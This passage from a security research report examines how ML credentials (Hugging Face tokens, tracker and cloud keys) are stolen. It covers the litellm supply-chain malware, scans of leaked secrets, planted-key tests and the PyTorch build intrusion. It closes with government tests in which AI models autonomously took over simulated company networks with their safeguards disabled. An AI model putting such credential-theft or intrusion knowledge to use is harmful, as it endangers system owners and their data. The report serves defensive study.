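- Hugging Face tokens, and the credentials and settings of AI tools such as Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor
- the environment variables of every running program that it had permission to read
- temporary credentials from the cloud metadata service
- the model providers' keys in the litellm gateway's own database

The environment variables are especially important for training jobs, which often receive their tracker key through them. Keeping the key out of files offers little protection, because the October code could read it even from an unrelated program running under the same account.

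The search of the gateway's database was written specifically for litellm. The code looked for the database's address in the environment variables and, if it found one, read the two tables where the gateway stores its providers' keys. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* also reports the theft of these keys. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) lists AI providers' keys as a main target, alongside cloud credentials and developers' other secrets. One infected gateway could therefore expose a whole company's keys for paid models, including those not stored on any employee's laptop.

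When the code obtained temporary AWS credentials, it also queried AWS for the identity they belonged to. AWS returns the identity only if the credentials are valid, so the attacker could tell straight away which ones worked.

On Linux and macOS, the backdoor repeated the theft every hour. This gave the attacker fresh temporary credentials for as long as the machine stayed infected, along with any secrets added since the last search. According to Park, the backdoor didn't work on Windows, although the first theft did.

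### Named targets and general searches

The table compares the three attacks. "Named" means a published analysis lists the kind of secret, or where it is stored, as something the code looked for. "General search" means no published analysis lists either, but the code would have taken the secret if it was in the environment variables or files the code copied.

| Kind of secret | torchtriton (December 2022) | litellm 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 (March 2026) | litellm 1.107.0 (October 2026) |
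|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face tokens | General search | General search | Named |
| Experiment-tracker keys | General search | General search | General search |
| Cloud keys | General search | Named | Named |
| Metadata service | Not reported | Named | Named |
| SSH keys | Named | Named | Named |
| Kubernetes credentials | General search | Named | Named |
| Keys for paid AI models | General search | General search | Named |

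Most of these attacks collected machine-learning tokens as part of a general search. The clear exception is the October code, which searched specifically for Hugging Face tokens, according to Upwind's analysis. Singh's shorter summary lists only "AI tool tokens", a broader category that may or may not include Hugging Face tokens.

Tracker keys are not a named target in any of the three programs, but this probably does little to protect them. All three programs collected environment variables, which often include a W&B key. A thief who later searches the results can identify tracker keys by their variable names, even if the malware contains no code specific to W&B.

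Code that collects only environment variables and a fixed list of files could miss a token stored only in a file outside that list, such as the one that Hugging Face's command-line tool saves. In March, a researcher who had logged in with that tool may have been less exposed than one who had put the same token in an environment variable. Replacing the token was still the safe response for both, because neither could know exactly what had left the machine.

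Three attacks are too few to establish a trend from general searches in 2022 to named AI targets in late 2026, and the attackers may have had nothing to do with each other. The October code was also made to run inside an AI gateway, so we should expect its list to include more AI services.

Attackers also hijacked Xinference, a library for running models on one's own servers, in April 2026, the same month as PyTorch Lightning. The Lightning maintainers' advice on which secrets to replace doesn't show what the code looked for. Maintainers have good reason to make such advice broad, because replacing extra secrets only takes some time, and an attacker may keep access to an account if a stolen secret isn't replaced.

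### Hostile code in model repositories

A model on Hugging Face can also contain malicious code that runs without any of the three triggers above. Some model files use pickle, a Python format that can hold code as well as numbers, and Python runs that code when a program loads the file. A repository can also include ordinary scripts. A user can run these by following the instructions on the model's page, or a library can run them if the user has allowed it to run code from the repository.

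Anyone with an account can upload a malicious repository without first stealing a secret, but the attacker has to persuade people to download it. In May 2026 someone did this by using OpenAI's name for a fake repository on Hugging Face that carried an infostealer. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found models on the site that stole credentials.

JFrog had already described about a hundred malicious models there in February 2024, including one that gave an outsider remote control of any computer that loaded it. An attacker with remote control can search for secrets by hand, while a credential stealer can collect them automatically from many machines at once.

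People who load models from Hugging Face are likely to have a Hugging Face token on the same machine, because they need one for private models and for public models whose owners approve each user. An infected model is therefore more likely to reach people with tokens to steal than a fake game installer carrying the same malware. A thief could use a token with write access to add malicious files to a repository that people already trust.

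Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and for suspicious instructions in pickle files. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only numbers and a description of them, so loading it doesn't run any code. This protects users from code in the weights, but not from a hostile script they run from the same repository.

### Ordinary infostealers

The infostealers that criminals sell to one another, such as RedLine and Lumma, mainly attack Windows computers and look first in the browser. They take saved passwords, cookies, autofill data and cryptocurrency wallets. Many can also copy files whose names or locations match a list that the buyer chooses. Whether an infostealer takes a Hugging Face token stored in a file therefore depends partly on the buyer's list, and an analysis of one sample may not hold for another.

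Even if the infostealer misses the owner's Hugging Face token, a thief with the right browser cookie may be able to open the website as the logged-in owner and create a new token. Replacing the old token has no effect on the new one, so the owner would have to notice and delete that too. The same applies to any tracker or cloud provider that lets a logged-in user create keys on its website.

LiteLLM's list for the March attack doesn't include browser data. The October code, delivered in a Python package, took browser passwords and cookies, as ordinary infostealers do. Anyone who installed it on a laptop needed to end all browser sessions, change saved passwords and replace every key on the machine. On a server without a browser, that part of the code would have found nothing.

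### From a target list to a theft

A list of the secrets that malware targets doesn't show that a particular machine held any of them, that they still worked, or that the attacker received them. Malware can fail, as the March code did on McMahon's laptop. On a machine without an internet connection, such as the compute nodes on some clusters, the code may run but be unable to send what it collects.

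Victims usually can't tell from their own network records which secrets were stolen. In both litellm attacks, the code encrypted the stolen data so that only the attacker could read it. A company that had recorded all its traffic could still see that a machine had contacted the attacker's domain, and roughly how much data it had sent. Finding no trace of the attack is also weak evidence that a machine was unaffected. According to Cornelißen, LiteLLM warned after the October attack that restarting a container or clearing out temporary files can remove the evidence.

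The October code could leave one useful trace in the victim's AWS account, a record of its request to identify the owner of the credentials it had. LiteLLM advised customers to look for this record around the time of installation, and then for any use of the same credentials from outside their machines. The record would suggest that the code had obtained working credentials, but outside use would be much stronger evidence that someone else had them.

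A list of targets can also be incomplete. The October backdoor could fetch and run new code every hour, and that code was not in the package researchers analyzed. The backdoor got its server's address from a GitHub account that has since been deleted, so it can no longer find the server. Cornelißen notes that machines infected before the deletion may already have received more code. The attacker could therefore have taken more from those machines than Upwind lists.

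There is some evidence that the attacker used AWS keys stolen in October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacker was trying them within about four and a half hours of the upload. That doesn't show whether anyone also tried the Hugging Face tokens that the same code collected.

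## Scans and counts of exposed secrets

Reading malicious code shows which secrets an attacker wanted, but not how many such secrets exist or how many the attacker got. Researchers try to estimate the first number by scanning public code for secrets that developers left there by accident, and the second by counting the victims of an attack. Published totals vary a lot, often because researchers count different things.

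### How a scan works

A scanner searches files for text that looks like a secret. Many services start their secrets with fixed letters, which makes this easy. For example, Hugging Face tokens begin with "hf_", and the public half of a long-term AWS key begins with "AKIA". GitGuardian can detect more than 550 types of secret. A database password has no standard format, so a scanner may look for random-looking text near a word such as "password", which produces more false alarms.

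Experiment-tracker keys are hard to find. W&B's older keys are 40 characters long with no prefix, and so are most git commit hashes. A scanner has to use the surrounding text to tell them apart, so scans probably undercount tracker keys.

The scanner then removes duplicates, which can reduce the total considerably. In their study of AI applications on model hubs, Gu and colleagues found a Hugging Face token belonging to the official account of Replicate, a company that hosts models. Replicate's staff had left the token in the container image of one of its applications, and it also appeared in the images of 76 other applications. Counting each distinct secret once would reduce these 77 leaks to one.

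Finally, the scanner can test whether a secret still works by sending the service a harmless request, such as asking whose token it is. This filters out revoked secrets and made-up examples copied from documentation, though the result holds only for the day of the test. Some secrets, such as SSH keys, are hard to test because they don't record which machines accept them. Researchers may also decide against testing because it means using someone else's secret without permission.

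Gu and colleagues' software flagged 936 Hugging Face applications that seemed to write secrets to their logs. The researchers checked 500 of them by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, which suggests about 176 real leaks among the 936. Many of the false alarms came from code that logged only part of a secret, such as its first five characters.

The software also missed some leaks. The researchers checked 100 unflagged applications from a group they considered especially risky and found two leaks, which they took as a sign that the software misses little. But they counted 30,876 applications that use secrets and write logs. If the software missed leaks in 2% of those, it missed about 600, more than three times as many as it probably found. The sample is too small and unusual to support that estimate, but the true number of log leaks could easily be higher than 176.

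### The 2026 study of model hubs

In June 2026, Gu and colleagues published a study of 972,546 public applications, which are small web programs that let visitors use a model. They collected 938,602 from Hugging Face, 25,340 from Replicate and 8,604 from ModelScope, a Chinese hub, between September 2024 and December 2025.

Hubs let developers store secrets outside an application's code and load them when it runs. On Hugging Face, 132,853 applications (14%) used 253,755 secrets stored this way. On Replicate, 6,094 applications used 11,525. These figures cover secrets that the hubs hold for their users, most of which are not known to have leaked.

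The researchers searched the applications' source code and container images for secrets that developers had written into files. They found 3,418 different secrets in 4,846 applications, or about one application in 200.

| Place | Different secrets found |
|---|---|
| Source code on Hugging Face | 2,934 |
| Source code on ModelScope | 197 |
| Container images on Hugging Face | 357 |
| Container images on Replicate | 393 |

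The rows add up to 3,881 because some secrets appeared in more than one place. Replicate has no public source code, so the researchers could search only its images. They found 393 secrets in 19,412 images on Replicate, compared with 357 in 713,613 images on Hugging Face. Replicate's rate is much higher, possibly because its developers build the images on their own computers, where it's easy to include a private settings file by mistake.

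The three most common kinds of secret were RSA private keys (662), keys for Alibaba's cloud (145) and Hugging Face tokens (125). The researchers also mention GitHub, OpenAI and Telegram, but not experiment trackers. People use RSA keys for SSH, securing websites and signing files, so we can't treat the 662 as SSH keys.

Hugging Face tokens made up less than 4% of the total, even though most of the applications were on Hugging Face. The company scans repositories for secrets, which may have led some owners to remove their tokens. Its scanner misses many secrets, since the researchers found nearly 3,000 in source code on the site.

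Application logs also leaked secrets. Hugging Face showed the button for viewing an application's logs only to its developers, but any user could get a public application's logs through the API. The site masked its own tokens in the logs but left other companies' secrets readable. Of 1,807 public applications with a remote editing feature turned on, 15 logged a token that would let a reader take over the application. The researchers also flagged 138 applications that seemed to log credentials typed in by visitors, such as OpenAI keys. Visitors could expose a key by pasting it into such an application, even if their own computers had no malware.

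The study does not report testing whether the 3,418 secrets still worked, so some may have been revoked or fake. It also covers only public applications. A company's private applications might contain fewer secrets because professionals wrote them, or more because nobody expected outsiders to look.

### Earlier and broader scans

The best-known count of working Hugging Face tokens dates from late 2023, when the Israeli company Lasso Security searched Hugging Face and GitHub for text shaped like a token, then queried Hugging Face to find out whether each one worked and what it permitted. Lasso found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. It reported that 655 users' tokens allowed writing, 77 of them to organisations' repositories. An attacker could have altered models including Meta's Llama 2 and EleutherAI's Pythia.

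Lasso's count of 1,681 tokens and Gu and colleagues' later count of 125 don't show whether leaks have become rarer, because Lasso searched GitHub as well as Hugging Face, while Gu and colleagues looked only at applications on model hubs. Lasso also counted only working tokens, so its total would have been higher by the later study's method. Its permission figures are out of date, because Hugging Face has since added more ways to limit tokens.

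In November 2025, the cloud security company Wiz searched GitHub for secrets leaked by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, and found working secrets from 65% of them. Wiz presumably left some companies out, since 65% of 50 isn't a whole number. It searched deleted copies of repositories and employees' personal projects as well as the companies' main code, so its result isn't comparable with that of an ordinary scan.

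Wiz found that a company it didn't name had leaked a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models, along with keys for the experiment tracker W&B that exposed training data for many of them. This is better evidence of the danger than a large count of exposed secrets, because Wiz checked what these secrets gave access to, but it doesn't show that a thief found them before Wiz did.

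The largest totals come from GitGuardian, which scans all public changes to code on GitHub. GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. It attributed about 1.3 million of them to AI services, an increase of 81%. That category includes keys for paid AI models, so it is not a count of secrets that give access to model repositories or training data.

Some of this growth reflects the growth of GitHub itself. The number of changes GitGuardian scanned rose by 43%, so the number of secrets per change fell slightly. GitGuardian's new edition puts the total for 2024 at about 21 million, down from 23,770,171 in the previous year's edition, which Kenney and colleagues cite. Measured against the older figure, the increase in 2025 would be 21%. GitGuardian may have changed its detectors or how it removes duplicates, both of which Kenney and colleagues list among the things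 that affect such a count. They also point out that detecting a secret doesn't establish that it worked or that anyone misused it.

### Stealer logs

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of Hugging Face, experiment-tracker or cloud accounts in stealer logs. The nearest figure comes from the security company Group-IB, which in 2023 found saved ChatGPT logins in logs from 101,134 infected computers. Infostealers evidently reach people who use AI, but most ChatGPT users don't train models or hold keys to a company's cloud storage.

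A useful count from stealer logs would be hard to make. The logs usually list the web addresses for which a browser had saved passwords, so a researcher could search for Hugging Face's. But a saved password doesn't show whether the account has private models or belongs to a company. Criminals also resell and combine logs, so the same computer can appear several times, often long after the infection.

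Such a search would also miss many important accounts, because employees who reach AWS through their employer's single sign-on may have no AWS password in the browser. It would miss any Hugging Face token that the infostealer copied from a file. For now, it isn't possible to say whether infostealers have taken hundreds of Hugging Face tokens or hundreds of thousands.

### Downloads of the litellm releases

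Counts of victims raise similar problems. For the March attack on litellm, the usual figure is FutureSearch's count of 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, traces that figure to Daniel Hnyk, who searched PyPI's public download records. For the October attack, Martin cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads over about two hours. By these counts, the two attacks look about the same size.

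However, PyPI puts the March total at more than 119,000, over twice as many. The totals probably differ mainly because sources disagree about how long the March versions were available. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* lists three of the conflicting times, from FutureSearch, the software company Sonatype and LiteLLM. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* gives another, and eSecurity Planet reports one from an investigation for Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building AI agents.

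| Source of the estimate | Period of risk on 24 March |
|---|---|
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes, ending at 11:25 UTC |
| Sonatype | At least two hours |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Red Sky Alliance | About three hours, ending at about 13:38 UTC |
| LiteLLM's advice to users | Until 16:00 UTC |
| Google's investigation | More than six hours |

Part of the disagreement is about when PyPI quarantined the package, which stopped people from downloading it. PyPI received the first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and imposed the quarantine 1 hour 12 minutes after that. If PyPI counted from the first malicious version, which the attackers uploaded at 10:39 UTC, the report arrived at about 11:58, half an hour after FutureSearch says the quarantine began.

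PyPI runs the registry, so its account is more likely to be right. If it is, the figure of 47,000 covers only about the first third of the exposure, and the two download totals are roughly consistent. The March release was then downloaded more than twice as often as the October one, assuming PyPI and Wiz counted in the same way.

The longest periods in the table may include a safety margin, since LiteLLM was telling users which installations to treat as suspect. Some companies also keep their own copies of PyPI's packages, and those copies could have kept supplying a malicious version after PyPI stopped. A company that checked only installations from the 46 minutes could therefore have missed an infected machine.

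### Why a download isn't an infected machine

PyPI's records list each download and the program that made it, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. One such program, bandersnatch, copies packages in bulk to other servers without installing them. *A surprising thing about PyPI's BigQuery data*, by hugovk, shows that totals are higher for all programs than for pip alone, so two people can get different counts from the same records depending on which programs they include.

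Build systems inflate the download count further. Many start each job on a clean machine and download every library again, so a busy project could have downloaded litellm 50 times that morning while exposing the same few secrets. Security researchers also download malicious packages to study them.

Some people who installed the package never ran the hostile code, especially those who had version 1.82.7 and didn't use litellm's gateway. Subtracting CryptoSlate's figure of 32,464 downloads for version 1.82.8 from Hnyk's total leaves about 14,500 for version 1.82.7.

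Download counts can also be too low. A company might download the package once, build it into a container image, and run that image on a hundred servers. The October figure covers only the package on PyPI, so it also leaves out anyone who got the malicious code through litellm's official Docker images. We can't determine from PyPI's records whether these effects cancel out.

Evidence that the malicious code ran is a better indicator of exposure. According to daily.dev, GitGuardian examined a sample of 30,353 code repositories for the earlier attack on the security scanner Trivy and found that 474 of them (1.6%) had run the malicious version on 19 or 20 March. A job that ran it may still have had no valuable secrets to steal.

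### The 2,500 organisations in the August data

In August 2026 several security companies described a collection of files stolen in the March attacks. According to most reports, about 2,500 organisations were affected.

| Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK | More than 2,500 | Organisations that may have been exposed |
| Hudson Rock | 2,488 | Business domains linked to files from build machines |
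| StepSecurity | 2,186 | Organisations in the dataset CloudSEK published |

The figures from CloudSEK, Hudson Rock and StepSecurity aren't independent. CloudSEK worked from roughly 434,000 files and Hudson Rock from 433,909, so they probably had the same collection or copies of it. StepSecurity recounted CloudSEK's data.

The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) warns that CloudSEK's totals are not a count of victims. CloudSEK got the files from confidential sources, not from the organisations, and judged for itself that they belonged to the campaign. eSecurity Planet and TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* are less cautious, and both report 434,000 build pipelines, which is almost certainly the number of files. Hudson Rock could link only 118,829 of the files to a company, and one pipeline can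 produce many files.

Linking a file to a company takes some judgement. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* describes a file containing an email address at the broadcaster SiriusXM but server addresses belonging to AdsWizz, a subsidiary. Anyone relying on the email address would have warned the wrong security team. Many other files held passwords and cloud keys but nothing to identify their owner, so the true number of organisations could be well above 2,500.

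A bigger problem with comparing this total to litellm's downloads is that the collection covers 19 to 24 March, and the malicious litellm versions appeared only on the last day. SOCRadar calls them the final stage of a theft that began with Trivy. Hudson Rock's first article attributes the whole collection to litellm, but its follow-up, *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches*, links the files from Cisco to the poisoned Trivy scanner. Many of the 2,500 organisations may therefore never have installed litellm.

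We therefore can't calculate an infection rate from the 119,000 downloads and 2,500 organisations. The attackers' claim doesn't help either. BleepingComputer, as quoted in Slashdot's *Popular LiteLLM PyPI Package Backdoored To Steal Credentials, Auth Tokens*, reported on the day of the attack that the group claimed to have data from hundreds of thousands of devices. That is more than PyPI's download count, and criminals who want to sell data or extort its owners have a reason to exaggerate.

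*Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026) breaks down StepSecurity's recount of the collection by type of secret. The average is about 36 secrets per organisation. The JWTs in the table are signed tokens that a service issues after a login, often valid for only a short time.

| Kind of secret | Organisations affected |
|---|---|
| JWTs | 999 |
| Private keys, including SSH keys | 480 |
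| AWS keys | 320 |
| GitLab personal tokens | 308 |
| GitHub personal tokens | 183 |
| OpenAI keys | 157 |

About 15% of the organisations lost an AWS key and 7% an OpenAI key. Kurmi also lists GitHub server tokens, Slack webhooks and Google API keys, but not Hugging Face tokens or tracker keys. Perhaps few of the build machines held these, since most software companies don't train models. CloudSEK's scanner may also have failed to recognise them.

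No comparable collection has surfaced for October. Five days after the attack, Martin reported that no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, possibly because companies were still investigating.

### Accidental leaks and theft by malware

The scans are a poor basis for estimating what malware takes, because secrets left in public by accident are not a representative sample of secrets on infected machines. A developer who never puts a token in public code won't appear in any scan of GitHub, but a malicious package installed by that developer can still copy the token from the home directory.

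JWTs were the most widespread secret in the March collection, affecting 46% of the organisations, but they aren't among the common kinds in Gu and colleagues' search of code and images. Build systems often create such tokens for a single job and hold them in memory, where malware can read them but a scan of public code can't find them. In GitGuardian's data, 28% of incidents began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, which outsiders can't search.

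Public leaks are also more likely to be noticed, because GitHub, Hugging Face and several security companies look for them and warn the owners, who may then revoke the secret. Owners may not notice a theft by malware, and TechRadar reports that some of the keys stolen in March still worked in August. Lasso's figures on write access have the same limitation, because they cover people who published their tokens in 2023. The tokens that the October litellm code copied could have had much wider or narrower permissions.

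## Tests with planted keys and intrusions by researchers

Counts of exposed and stolen secrets don't show whether anyone used them. To find out, researchers can plant a working but harmless key where a thief might find it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so any attempt shows that someone has found it. Other researchers break into systems themselves and report the flaw to the owner. Their intrusions show how far an attacker could get from one machine.

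### How a planted key works

Most planted keys are AWS keys. A researcher creates an AWS user with few or no permissions and leaves its key in a settings file somewhere such as GitHub. When someone sends AWS a request signed with that key, AWS logs the time, the sender's network address, the software used and the action requested. *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, published on prog.world, used keys from Canarytokens, a free service that generates them and emails their owner when someone uses one.

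"Use" here means any signed request, including one that AWS refuses. Often the request only looks up the key's owner, as in the October litellm code. A thief might do this before selling a key, but security companies also test keys they find. In a test that the SANS Internet Storm Center published, one company was responsible for most uses of the keys on GitHub.

AWS's log doesn't record when someone copied the key. If researchers leave a key on GitHub, they can only measure the time from publication to first use, and the thief may spend most of that time finding the key. If they leave it on a server they run, they can also log when someone copies it and measure how long the thief then takes to use it.

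### Keys left on public websites

ramimac (2024), in *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, lists 11 earlier tests, mostly on GitHub, and calls them a genre of their own. Some found very fast use. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* gives its result in the title.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, went further in 2023 by letting an attacker keep using a planted key. *CloudKeys in the Air* describes how the team copied random public GitHub repositories, added a file containing an AWS key, and immediately deleted the file so that the key remained only in the repository's history. GitHub detected the key and told AWS, which restricted it within two minutes. Less than four minutes later, an attacker's software began exploring the account. When Unit 42 lifted the restriction, the software made more than 400 requests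 in seven minutes and started large machines in several regions to mine cryptocurrency.

For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus, which is building a tool that warns owners about changes to repository settings, put one key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories. It then made each repository public for one of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period. The first use of a key came after six minutes, and no outsider reached the repositories that were public for only 60 seconds.

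Three outside parties used the keys a total of 139 times. One operation made 126 of the requests, all to check that a key still worked. A machine running an open-source secret scanner made eight. The other five came from a machine that listed the servers and databases in the account, the only sign of anyone looking further. Between 32 and 42 of the 75 keys were used at least once, depending on how many were found by more than one party. Making a repository private again didn't stop its keys from being used, and 38 of the uses came afterwards.

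AWS took 4.5 to 9 hours to restrict the keys in this test, far longer than in Unit 42's. GitHub may check new changes faster than it checks old code in a repository that has just become public.

Thieves watch some websites much more closely than others. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* reports that a key on GitHub was used 43 times within an hour, a key on GitLab twice, and a key on Bitbucket not at all within 48 hours. ramimac left a key on GitLab for a week, and nobody used it. Both attribute the difference partly to GitHub's live feed of new changes, which software can follow easily.

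The company Cybenari planted one key in each of several kinds of place. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports that the key on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, was first used in under a minute, the one on PyPI after 119 seconds, and the one on GitHub after 127 seconds. First use took 50 minutes on the text-sharing site Pastebin, 47 hours on a web server, and 6.9 days on Docker Hub, which hosts container images. With only one key per place, the exact times mean little, but the gap between two minutes and nearly a week is probably real.

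Replacing a key doesn't help if the replacement leaks in the same way. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds*, the security company Clutch replaced its planted keys every hour and leaked the new ones, which attackers misused at the same rate.

### Keys left on decoy servers

Two tests from 2026 measured how quickly thieves use a key once they have copied it. In CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), researchers set up a server that looked like part of an AI company's systems and left AWS keys in its settings files. Over five days they recorded seven cases in which someone read a key and then used it. The delay between reading and use was 30 to 105 seconds in six cases and 37 minutes in the seventh.

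In five of the six fast cases, one machine copied the key and a different machine used it. Some of the second machines had never contacted the decoy, so someone must have passed them the key. One group of machines was still testing a key 17 hours after the researchers had shut the server down.

In the other test, described in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026), the researcher gave out 52 sets of temporary AWS credentials over six days. On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 of them. Ten seconds later it tried to run the cheapest text model on Bedrock, the AWS service for paid AI models. AWS refused all 19 requests because the researcher had denied the credentials all permissions. A machine in Brussels did the same on 3 September, also after ten seconds. The thefts came from six machines, which may all have belonged to one person.

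The table compares these times with those from public websites. It includes a test by the security company Entro, which Cabra describes in *LLMjacking in the Wild*.

| Test | Where the keys were | Start of the measurement | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | GitHub | AWS restricts the key | Just under 4 minutes |
| Codatus | GitHub | Repository becomes public | 6 minutes at the fastest |
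| Cabra | GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit | Publication | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest |
| CyberDesserts | Decoy AI server | Thief copies the key | 30 to 105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in one |
| hrbrmstr | Decoy servers | Thief copies the key | 10 seconds, on two occasions |

Finding a key on a public website apparently takes thieves longer than using it, which their software can do within seconds. Malware copies keys straight from the victim's machine, so an attacker could use one almost immediately, but might also collect thousands and sort through them later. The tests don't show which is more common, although the October litellm attacker was trying stolen AWS keys within hours.

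### What the thieves tried to do

Entro gave its planted keys real but limited permissions, so thieves could explore the account. One checked how much the account's owner spent on AWS. Another asked nine times which AI models were available, using what appeared to be an ordinary web browser, which suggests a person rather than a script. Attackers then tried hundreds of times to run models, but AWS blocked every attempt. Running paid AI models on someone else's account is called LLMjacking.

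The security company Permiso let thieves run models on a decoy account and recorded every prompt and answer. Its *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes an attacker who used the account to run a sexual role-play chat service for another site's paying or visiting users. In CyberDesserts' test, one thief spent six minutes checking whether a key gave access to storage, which is useful for stealing data, and to email and text messaging, which are useful for sending spam.

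This suggests that many thieves want computing power, AI models or a way to send messages. But the decoy accounts apparently held no valuable weights or training data, so the tests can't show whether thieves would have taken any they found.

For the academic study *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), researchers set up decoy storage buckets, some named after companies, containing instructions for logging in to a server by SSH. Visitors downloaded files, uploaded malicious programs and deleted what was there. Someone followed the instructions exactly and tried to log in to the server in only eight cases, but these show that some thieves read what they take and try to use it to reach another machine.

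### Thefts that planted keys miss

Careful thieves avoid planted keys. The attacker in Unit 42's test seemed to keep a list of AWS accounts that leaked keys too often, including Unit 42's. The team had to create new accounts with random details before the attacker would use its keys again. Nobody used the keys that Unit 42 had first published in a simple encoding, although standard scanners can read that encoding. The fact that nobody used a planted key is therefore weak evidence that nobody saw it.

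Nobody seems to have published a test with planted Hugging Face or experiment-tracker tokens. In hrbrmstr's test, the thieves looked for the settings of AI coding tools such as Claude, Cursor and Aider, and for OpenAI and Anthropic credentials. None of the file names hrbrmstr lists is specific to Hugging Face or a tracker, but the thieves also requested .env files, which can hold any of these secrets.

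Results for AWS keys may not carry over to Hugging Face tokens. A thief can use an AWS key to get computing power within minutes, but may have to look through private repositories to learn whether a Hugging Face token is worth anything. Thieves might therefore use these tokens less often, or more slowly and carefully.

The larger weakness is that most of these tests measure software that searches public places. Secrets stolen by malware go only to the attacker and anyone the attacker sells them to, so the times and rates from GitHub don't show how many of the secrets stolen through litellm were later used.

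Planted keys can record theft from private systems if a company puts them among its real secrets. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how the company, which makes monitoring software, had planted AWS keys in the settings of its build system. In April 2025 an intruder exploited a flaw in an automated job, copied secrets from those settings, and tested them with TruffleHog, a tool that finds secrets and checks whether they work. The test triggered an alert, and Grafana contained the intrusion within minutes. It found no sign that the intruder had reached production systems or customer data.

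Grafana had paid for keys that are hard to recognise as decoys. The free kind would have produced no alert, because TruffleHog identifies them without contacting AWS.

Tracebit, which sells planted keys, tried the same idea on the malicious code from the Trivy attack. *Detecting CICD supply chain attacks with canary credentials* describes how the company changed the code to display the stolen secrets instead of sending them away, then ran it in a build job. The code collected the planted AWS keys along with the job's other secrets. This confirms that malware of this kind would steal planted keys, though Tracebit itself programmed the code to use the key afterwards.

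Researchers could imitate ordinary infostealer theft more closely by logging in to decoy accounts on a computer they had infected on purpose. They have done so with email accounts, but apparently not with accounts for storing or training models.

### The PyTorch build system

In January 2024 security researchers described breaking into the build system of PyTorch, the library an attacker had targeted with the fake torchtriton package. PyTorch ran some build jobs on its own machines. Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub, and the project's build system may then run the proposed code to test it. PyTorch required a maintainer to approve these runs only for people who had never contributed.

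Researchers began by fixing a typo in PyTorch, according to Willison (2024). After PyTorch accepted the fix, the code in their later pull requests ran on a PyTorch build machine without approval, and they were able to keep their access to the machine.

According to SecurityWeek, they collected other jobs' secrets from that machine, including several AWS keys and GitHub tokens. Praetorian, the security company that presented the research, says this access was enough to add code directly to PyTorch's main branch, upload malicious releases and put backdoors in the organisation's other projects. Millions of machines that train models run PyTorch, so a malicious release could have exposed many other companies' secrets.

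The researchers reported the problem, and according to Willison, it had been dealt with by the time they published. They advised projects to require approval for every outside contributor, not only new ones. That blocks this way in, but it doesn't limit what an attacker could do after reaching a build machine by another route.

The PyTorch attack began with a proposed code change, but a malicious package running on the same build machine with the same access could have followed much the same path from there. The case is therefore good evidence that one compromised build machine could give an attacker access to a major project's code and releases. It is weaker evidence about private weights or training buckets, because the researchers were trying to gain control of a public library.

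Adnan Khan, one of the PyTorch researchers, had found a similar weakness at GitHub. In *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, Khan (2023) describes reaching internal GitHub systems and secrets. Khan thought an attacker could very likely have used this access to put malicious code into the standard machines that run GitHub customers' build jobs. GitHub paid a $20,000 reward.

Praetorian says the whole project produced dozens of reports and more than $250,000 in rewards, so PyTorch wasn't an isolated case. But researchers choose targets that look vulnerable and usually publish their successes, so we can't infer from their results how often criminals take the same path, or what share of build systems would have blocked it.

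### AI models in a simulated company network

Intrusions like these used to take skilled people days or weeks. A thief holding a stolen secret has to work out what it opens, find further secrets and get past any protections, and for most stolen secrets this may not have been worth the effort. AI models that can do this work alone could make it worthwhile for more of them.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger protections and no deliberate openings. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network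 in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute puts the median cost at $168. At the median cost, an attacker could make one such attempt against each of 100 organisations for $16,800.

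Three conditions made the test easier than a real intrusion. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions of the models from helping with attacks. There was no security team to notice the model and shut it out, as Grafana's team did with its intruder. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. That extra access may be closer to reality for an attack that begins with a stolen secret, because the secret also gives the attacker some initial access.

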